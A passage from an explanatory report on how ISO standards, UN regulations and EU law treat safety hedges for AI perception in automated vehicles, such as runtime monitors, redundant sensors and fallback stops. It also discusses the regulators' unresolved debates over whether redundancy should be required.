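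The example architecture has places for such hedges. The software that prepares the images serves as a simple runtime monitor. It can reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show signs of camera damage, and a rejection can trigger a safe state in the surrounding system. The network's detections also go into a database of objects, where the system combines them with information from other channels.

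However, Hawkins leaves out most of the work on these hedges. The example doesn't say how well the software recognises unusable images, what the safe state is or how many missed signs another channel would catch. It also doesn't cover monitoring after release or hardware failures, which Hawkins assumes developers address elsewhere. These omissions are reasonable in a 24-page introduction, and Hawkins states that it doesn't address every requirement. But Hawkins is a much better guide to building and testing a network than to choosing a hedge for the network's errors.

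### A worked example with fallback thresholds

Abbaspour and colleagues, all at the chipmaker Qualcomm, give more detail on hedges in their example of hands-off driving, in which perception software checks whether the road is suitable. They derive nine requirements from the method in ISO/PAS 8800, including these:

- The software combines GPS, camera and radar to check the car's location.
- If its confidence that the road is suitable falls below 0.80, it must alert the driver and start to slow the car within 0.1 seconds.
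- If one sensor delivers no valid data for more than 0.2 seconds, the software must change how much weight it gives each sensor.
- If the combined confidence stays below 0.75 for more than 0.1 seconds, the car must switch to a mode with a lower maximum speed.

All these numbers come from the paper, not from ISO/PAS 8800, so another developer could choose quite different ones. The example also has no calibration requirement, although the confidence thresholds depend on calibration.

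One requirement sets two limits that don't match. The software must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It produces at least five results a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each result counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time, so the second limit is 1,800 times stricter.

The example links the software to a risk target for the whole car. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest a target of no more than one undesired event in a million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification every ten hours is one every 1,000 kilometres. To meet the target, the driver and the car's other hedges would have to keep all but one in 1,000 of these errors from causing an undesired event. If tests show that the risk is too high, the developers tighten the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold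 from 0.80 to 0.85. This will probably increase the number of needless alerts, and the paper sets no limit on those.

### Monitors with and without AI

A monitor may fall under a different standard from the network it monitors. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI model and the AI system that contains it, while ISO 26262 applies to the complete vehicle function and to components that aren't AI models. ISO 21448 also applies to functions with complex sensors, such as cameras.

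A checker with fixed rules, such as the lidar algorithm in Perception Simplex, therefore falls mainly under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. An autoencoder that checks for unfamiliar images is itself an AI model, and ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly covers AI used as a safety mechanism. Its developers would have to guard against its errors too. This is necessary because such a monitor can reject a real person, as the one in SMIRK did when a construction worker looked unfamiliar.

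Skoglund and colleagues studied software that uses AI to estimate the charge of an electric car's battery. A simple monitor measures voltage and temperature and blocks the estimate when it could lead to dangerous overheating. This lets developers assign the strictest safety requirements to the monitor, much as in ASIL decomposition. But the monitor has to be able to intervene for every type of AI failure; otherwise, some safety requirements remain with the AI.

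Perception monitors rarely meet this condition. Overheating always raises a battery's temperature, which a sensor can measure directly, but no comparable measurement reveals every missed pedestrian. In most cases, some of the safety requirements will therefore still apply to the perception network, however many hedges are added.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers similar topics for all industries. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements, but the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the identical text as a national standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

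The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III. Deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't use these classes, so a carmaker that follows it doesn't have to assign a pedestrian detector to one.

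The report is more useful for its descriptions of three system designs:

- **Switching.** A monitor looks for unusual inputs, outputs or internal values and hands control to a simpler backup when it finds them. The report advises developers to consider which faults the monitor can detect, how those faults become visible, how well different monitors perform and what the system does after an alarm. If the monitor also uses AI, they have to consider how independent it is of the main system.
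- **Supervision.** A separate function keeps the AI's decisions within safe limits, sometimes called a safety cage. Limits that are too tight remove the benefit of using AI. Fixed limits are also often unsuitable for moving systems. A rule that makes a car brake when an obstacle is 10 metres away works at 30 km/h, but at 50 km/h the car needs about 16 metres to stop.
- **Redundancy.** Several networks vote. To make shared errors less likely, the report suggests different development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors, hardware and kinds of AI.

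According to the report, developers can combine these designs, and one of them can be sufficient. That is doubtful for a perception network, because a second network or a monitor may share its errors.

The supervisor can also be a person but, according to the report, this sometimes creates new risks. In the report's example, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice. The driver doesn't know about the ice, can't understand why the car is going so slowly, and takes over.

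The advice on common-cause failures is weaker. According to the report, developers can use verification, validation and simulation to argue that redundant networks are free of them. But simulation can only put an upper limit on the rate of shared errors. Suppose one network misses 300 simulated pedestrians and the other detects them all. By the rule of three, the second network could still miss up to 1% of the pedestrians that the first misses. If each network misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians overall, both could miss the same pedestrian in up to 10 cases per million, compared with 1 per million if their errors were independent. The simulation might also leave out the conditions that cause both networks to fail.

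ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) registered a successor, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, on 6 May 2024. Part 1 is for requirements, Part 2 for guidance and Part 3 for examples. The change from a technical report to a technical specification is significant because a specification can contain requirements and a report cannot. The proposal for Part 2 includes using conventional safety functions to protect a system that uses AI, which is the principle behind a simple checker.

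### ISO/TS 5083 for complete driving systems

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, covers the safety of a complete ADS. It is therefore relevant to decisions that affect more than the perception network, such as whether the vehicle needs a second sensor channel and how it reaches a safe stop.

Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, gives the annex's title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI – application to automated driving systems". ISO/PAS 8800 lists TS 5083 as one of the documents under which developers can analyse hazards for the whole vehicle.

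Developers can use the documents together to close a gap in the stop-sign example. The vehicle-level analysis determines how many signs the vehicle is allowed to miss, and ISO/PAS 8800 helps developers turn that limit into requirements for the network. If the network can't meet them in fog, its developers report this, and the system engineers can add a hedge. They then have to repeat the vehicle-level analysis, because a hedge such as slowing down can create new hazards, including rear-end collisions.

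### The planned ISO 8800 series

ISO plans to develop ISO/PAS 8800 into a series of full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements. ISO listed Part 1 as a preliminary project in March 2026 and registered it as an active one on 7 October, the same day it registered Part 2. ISO had earlier planned another PAS, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, but abandoned the proposal in March (stage 00.98).

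| Document | Type | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification | Published December 2024, due for revision |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Parts 1 to 3 | Technical specification | Registered May 2024 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Technical specification | Published 2025 |
| ISO 8800-1 and 8800-2 | International Standard | Registered October 2026 |
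| ISO/TR 25016 and 25026 | Technical report | Begun June 2026 |

Both parts of the ISO 8800 series are at stage 20.00, which means ISO has registered the projects but the working group hasn't yet produced drafts for the committee to comment on. ISO standards usually take about three years to develop, so 2029 is a reasonable guess for publication.

Neither part is likely to contain detailed rules for perception networks. Part 2 will apply to every kind of AI and every use in a vehicle, and ISO intends later parts to refine Part 2's requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. A requirement for a specific kind of monitor or for tests of shared errors would fit better in those later parts.

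The two technical reports may help sooner. TR 25016, the use-case report that DIN lists, could include the work on other channels and monitors that the BSI example leaves out. ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* will be TR 25026, from the same working group. Both reports can recommend a good way to measure a hedge but can't require developers to use it.

### How much risk reduction a hedge earns

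Critics often say that safety standards list measures without giving developers a way to work out how much each one reduces the risk. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German research project ExamAI, makes this criticism of the tables in older functional safety standards, which specify the measures developers should use for a given integrity level. The paper considers adding similar tables for AI, in which the measures for each level would have to be as effective as those for conventional software. But nobody could check this, because the standards define no metric for effectiveness.

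The paper appeared before ISO/PAS 8800, but much of its criticism still applies. Clause 10 requires an argument that the measures are effective, and an annex describes common performance metrics, but a developer still can't look up how much credit to take for a second camera network or an out-of-distribution monitor. Two assessors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same hedge, and a manufacturer could be tempted to choose the cheapest listed hedge.

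Other areas of engineering do use such numbers. Werling and colleagues note that IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, links each integrity level to a range of failure rates. For example, a protective function at the second-lowest level may fail on average between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times it is needed, so it reduces the risk by a factor of 100 to 1,000. ISO 26262 assigns its levels through tables, without calculating a permitted failure rate for each hazard. Werling and colleagues argue that even approximate calculations often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative ones.

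The main reply to the criticism is that no single number would be right for every vehicle. In the wet-lens assurance example, the monitor caught 95% of the network's ordinary misses but only half of those with a wet lens. In a dry ODD, it would reduce undetected misses by a factor of 20. If a fifth of the misses involved a wet lens, the factor would be about 7, and if half did, less than 4. A table that gave this monitor a fixed factor of 20 would dangerously overstate its benefit in a rainy city.

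The acceptable risk varies too. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes how developers using ISO 21448 derive a separate criterion for each kind of hazardous behaviour. Some of the benchmarks they can use are based on statistics from the country where the vehicle will be sold, so a monitor could be sufficient in one market and insufficient in another even if it had the same effect in both.

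This is a good argument against fixed credits, but it doesn't justify leaving the measurement method open. A standard could require developers to measure each hedge in the conditions of their own ODD, report the result with a confidence limit and test whether the hedge fails on the same inputs as the network. It could also require them to count needless interventions. The numbers would still differ between vehicles, but assessors could compare how developers obtained them. For very rare failures, developers would still have to argue from the design.

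## What vehicle regulations require

Vehicle regulations are legally binding, but a manufacturer can sell cars without following ISO/PAS 8800. In the European Union and Japan, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle doesn't comply. Under both systems, a manufacturer can use the work it did to follow an ISO document as evidence that it meets a regulation.

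On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first global rules for complete automated driving systems. It adopted them in two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, because its members belong to different treaties.

### Two treaties with different force

According to AFP, UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 contain identical rules. Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, including the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. They accept each other's approvals, so a vehicle approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to that agreement. They were among 13 parties that voted for GTR No. 26 under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals.

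Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted and take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object by then. If they don't, it should apply from about 30 January 2027, except in countries that opt out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote, but that doesn't fit the treaty procedure.

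The vote established GTR No. 26 at once, but the GTR binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start that process and to give WP.29 written reasons if it can't adopt the text. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the GTR into its regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database that summarises UN documents on vehicle regulation. China told GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, that the Chinese regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

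### Duties when perception fails

The most direct duty concerns ordinary driving. Under the early 2026 draft that Sidley quotes, the ADS "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving task. Its driving must not cause a collision, and it must try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. A car that drives on because its network missed a pedestrian at a crossing would therefore break the rules. A missed pedestrian 500 metres away is probably not "relevant". The draft sets no numerical performance limits, such as an acceptable number of misses per million.

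There are separate duties for failures, but it is less clear how far they cover perception errors. Regulation No. 185 refers to "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". These words fit a broken camera, but a working camera network that misses people in fog has a functional insufficiency, not a fault. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation, under which the three terms have no separate meanings and cover any failure in the system's ability to drive within its ODD. Read literally, that includes the network's misses in fog. The proposal lists three kinds of problem: warning signals from other vehicle systems, faults that a driver would notice without a warning, and faults within the ADS itself. All three suggest that something has broken, so a manufacturer could argue that functional insufficiencies are excluded. Under either reading, the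 vehicle can respond only to a failure it has recognised, and the summaries give no minimum detection rate for its monitor.

A vehicle that can't continue safely has to fall back to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for the state in which a fallback ends. According to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the driving requirements determine when a vehicle needs to reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The vehicle should come to a full stop with its parking brake on, and it can end up stopped in its lane. In September 2026, Canada proposed adding the shoulder and a parking space as examples of where to stop, and requiring the ADS to select a suitable condition as well as try to reach it.

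What happens after a stop is also unsettled. A UK paper from the same month lists collisions, faults and leaving the ODD among the reasons for a fallback, and raises open questions about the vehicle's duties afterwards. Experts working on the guidance postponed deciding what to do when the chosen stopping place contributes to a collision. These details matter because a vehicle can cause further injuries by pulling over after a first impact, as the taxi did in the Cruise accident in San Francisco.

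Some systems rely on a person in the vehicle to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want to amend the rules so that such a system must carry out the fallback itself if there is too little time for a handover. This would help particularly with late detections. For example, if a network recognises dense fog only two seconds before a hazard, a passenger who is reading has too little time to respond to an alert.

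### The safety case and in-service monitoring

Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks. In its safety case, the manufacturer must argue that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and support this with simulations, track tests and driving on real roads. A late amendment to the GTR, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires the manufacturer to document each simulation tool's purpose and limits. For a perception hedge, one such limit might be that the simulator can't reproduce water drops on a lens.

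The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A UK proposal for the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would let manufacturers apply this in different ways, such as comparing the system with a model of a reference driver or comparing its behaviour with that of a careful driver.

The choice could affect which hedges count. At 50 km/h, a reference driver who reacts one second after seeing a pedestrian and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 30 metres to stop. A car that brakes equally hard but reacts in 0.2 seconds needs only 19 metres. The car looks much safer on these figures, but the comparison is fair only if it includes cases in which the network never detects the pedestrian. Under a behaviour-based comparison, the car could also get credit for slowing beside parked vans when nobody is visible, as a careful driver would.

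After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the events to report include systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements. A network's repeated failure to detect wheelchair users would qualify, but the manufacturer would have to discover it first. The European Commission has studied measures that could give earlier warning, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of human drivers. Its best measure, the distance to the vehicle ahead, had an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. However, an automated car can't calculate its distance to an object it has failed to detect, so the worst perception errors could leave this measure unchanged.

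The late amendments to the GTR require visual images from 7 seconds before a recorded event to 7 seconds after it. Investigators could check whether a person was visible in the images and compare this with the system's output. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so such a recording would cover the full time from detection to impact. A near miss that triggers no recording would still go unnoticed.

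Another proposal on reporting system failures revises the wording on loss of redundancy, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Depending on the final text, a manufacturer whose vehicles have two channels could have more to report than one whose vehicles have a single channel, because only a vehicle with a backup can lose redundancy.

### Whether redundancy is mandatory

Paragraph 5.3.1.16 of the GTR deals with redundancy most directly. As amended in June 2026, it requires manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, and the responses it covers include fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems or removal of automated driving functions. The word "or" makes these alternatives, so a manufacturer describes whichever response its car uses, such as switching to an independent lidar channel after a camera failure or stopping.

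UN Regulation No. 79, on steering, has a similar, older list of possible responses to an electronic failure: operating with a partial system, switching to a separate backup or removing the function. Those options suit components that either work or report a fault. A perception network can fail on one pedestrian and work normally a second later, without any fault that would trigger the backup.

No particular form of redundancy is therefore mandatory. Sidley likewise concluded from the earlier draft that it required no specific technology. Applied to the five kinds of hedge, the rules come to this:

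| Hedging measure | What the UN rules require |
|---|---|
| Redundant networks or sensors | A description, if the response to a failure relies on them |
| Enlarged detections | Nothing specific |
| Runtime monitor | A response to failures and to leaving the ODD, with any method of detecting them |
| Independent checker | Nothing specific |
| Fallback | Mandatory, but the manufacturer chooses the manoeuvre and the stopping place |

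A design without redundancy still has to meet the other duties. If glare can blind all of a car's cameras at once, the manufacturer must show in the safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. One authority could accept that argument, while another could reject it and so make a second kind of sensor necessary for that vehicle.

GRVA submitted a guidance document to WP.29 on 13 November 2026 to make such decisions more consistent. It covers failure situations, evidence for the safety case and reporting after release. It is meant to explain the existing requirements, so it can't make redundancy a new requirement. WP.29 hasn't adopted it yet. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date, about two months after Regulation No. 185 should take effect. The first approvals under the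 regulation could come before the guidance is final.

### The UN group on AI

Neither UN text contains a method for assessing a neural network. The United Kingdom and Germany had raised this problem in early 2025, when they proposed an informal working group on AI. According to the summary of their proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how developers had built the AI.

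The group is writing a reference document on AI in regulated safety systems. The August 2026 draft, described by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), sorts risks by stage of development, from specification and training data to operation. It includes perception as one use of AI and suggests practices drawn from ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. These are illustrative, so a manufacturer wouldn't have to adopt any of them, but an assessor could use the list to ask, for instance, why a developer had not tested for a known weakness.

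The group was due to report by June 2026, but WP.29 extended its mandate by a year. In July, the chairs proposed reorganising the draft document because of problems with its structure. By November, small teams were rewriting the introduction and two sections, and the group now plans to submit a formal version for WP.29's session in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Working documents are due 12 weeks before the session, so the group has to finish by about the end of March.

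Some governments want more than a reference document. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* (2026), Sweden argued in March 2026 that authorities will eventually need clear instructions for assessing AI. When WP.29 discussed creating the group, the EU insisted that the group's work must not rule out binding requirements later.

In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested an alternative in which manufacturers would run an audited AI management system covering data, training, testing, model changes and monitoring in operation. This would avoid separate tests for each AI product and new approvals for each model update. It would suit networks that change every few weeks, but an audit of procedures can't show that a particular monitor catches enough missed pedestrians. The proposal is also in tension with a WP.29 paper, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road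 vehicles* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024), which states that AI software updates should not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. Under either approach, it would matter a great deal whether a retrained pedestrian detector counts as a significant change, since it can lose abilities that the previous version had.

### Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems

At a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, Japan proposed that the working group examine end-to-end driving models. Japan sees advantages in them, including flexible responses to traffic and lower costs, because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is concerned that people can't easily see how such a model reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

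All three concerns affect hedging. In a modular system, investigators can check whether a pedestrian was on the object list. If not, the developer can improve the detector or add another channel. If so, the problem lies later, in prediction or planning. An end-to-end model may have no such list, so investigators might not be able to tell which hedge would have prevented a crash. Poor reproducibility also makes it hard to show that a new hedge would have worked in the same situation.

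Japan proposes to identify and discuss the issues, then decide whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements before considering changes to the text. It has not proposed a ban or a mandatory second system. End-to-end AI is now on the working group's list for its second phase, which was due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026.

The mandate for that phase requires proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral, which limits the rules that could be written for end-to-end systems. Requiring every such model to run beside a classical driving system, as in NVIDIA's design, would be hard to reconcile with the mandate. A rule that every manufacturer must be able to establish after a crash whether the vehicle had recognised the person would fit better, because it would apply to all designs.

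### EU Regulation 2022/1426

The EU has had its own binding rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the ADS of a fully automated vehicle. Like the UN texts, it relies on performance requirements, tests, documents and audits, and it does not prescribe how many perception channels a vehicle must have.

It does suggest a figure for acceptable risk. A footnote gives the example of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on existing accident data. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or over three years for 1,000 cars driving day and night. The figure is only indicative and covers the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer would have to decide how much of that risk to allow for perception errors.

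The current version dates from 24 March 2026, when an amendment on automated valet parking took effect. Under the scheme for driverless vehicles, a manufacturer can register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting this limit for valet parking, where a car drives itself to and from a parking space. The limit remains for other uses, such as robotaxis.

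In return, the amendment adds stricter requirements. The car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, including those that cross or cut in. The manufacturer must specify the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object around the parked car, behind a curve, on ramps and elsewhere, and the car must detect it and stop.

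The duty to avoid all collisions makes low speed an important hedge. If a person steps out from between parked cars 3 metres ahead, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time only from speeds up to about 18 km/h, however good its sensors are. Sensors installed in the car park could detect the person earlier and give the car a second channel, but the amendment makes them optional.

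The tests are better at finding obvious weaknesses than rare errors. The amendment lists eight positions for an object in the car's path. If a car passes one test in each position and the positions are equally difficult, its true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. Authorities can require additional tests, and they set the pass and fail criteria. A manufacturer that specifies a standing child as the smallest object has not shown that the car detects a toddler sitting on the ground.

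### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to explicitly requiring redundancy. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Under the article, developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but they may also use other methods.

Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to cars. The AI Act lists the EU's vehicle-approval laws in a separate part of its first annex, and Article 2 exempts products under those laws from most of the requirements for high-risk AI. Instead, Article 109 amends Regulation 2019/2144, the law on general vehicle safety, so that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under that law for AI safety components.

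Regulation 2022/1426 is one of those sets of detailed rules, so a future amendment could bring the ideas in Article 15 into vehicle approval. The March 2026 amendment didn't obviously do so. Its stated reasons are technical progress, valet parking and alignment with the UN rules, with no mention of the AI Act. A manufacturer therefore can't fail vehicle approval simply because its perception network lacks the technical redundancy mentioned in Article 15.

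In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay would matter for products to which Article 15 applies directly, but it would make little difference for cars. Cars are affected more by when the Commission next revises the vehicle rules and how much of Article 15 it includes.

### Technology-neutral rules or prescribed redundancy

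Supporters of technology-neutral rules want regulators to judge what a vehicle does and leave its design to the manufacturer. In comments to NHTSA, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators backed the draft GTR's preference for performance-based over prescriptive requirements (AAMVA, 2026). A rule that specifies today's sensors could prevent manufacturers from using better ones, or require them to install parts that no longer improve safety.

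A regulation that requires redundancy can also fail to provide the intended protection. If it required both cameras and lidar, a car that fused them in one network would comply, even if that network detected almost nothing without lidar, as BEVFusion did in tests. If it required two networks, a manufacturer could train both on the same images, leaving them prone to many of the same errors.

The argument for prescribing redundancy starts from the fact that no authority can test a car for long enough to confirm that dangerous failures are rare enough. Authorities have to rely largely on the manufacturer's safety argument, and they still lack an agreed way to assess AI. But an inspector can at least verify that a car has a separate channel and that this channel can stop the car.

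Mutual recognition strengthens this argument. If one authority accepts a weak safety case under Regulation No. 185, the car can go on sale in other countries that apply the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom explained in January 2026 that the draft's expertise requirements apply only to the authority granting approval. The UK has since found that some requirements in the regulation have no matching instructions for assessing them. A fixed minimum would give manufacturers less room to seek out a lenient authority.

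Regulations could require redundancy in perception without specifying the parts, as brake rules do. Under UN Regulation No. 13-H, a car must still be able to brake at 2.44 m/s² or more after a failure in its main braking system. Carmakers usually meet this requirement with two separate hydraulic circuits, but the requirement is for how well the car can still brake. A similar test for perception could disable one type of sensor, or delete a pedestrian from one network's output, and check whether the car still avoids the pedestrian. The wording of such a rule would not exclude a camera-only car, but to pass the sensor test the car would have to stop safely after losing its cameras, which would be difficult.

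Such a test would reveal when a car's channels depend on each other, but it would not measure how often two working channels miss the same pedestrian. A regulation could address this by requiring the tests for shared errors suggested earlier for ISO standards. Both requirements would fit the mandate for the UN's second phase because they concern performance and don't specify any sensor. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.
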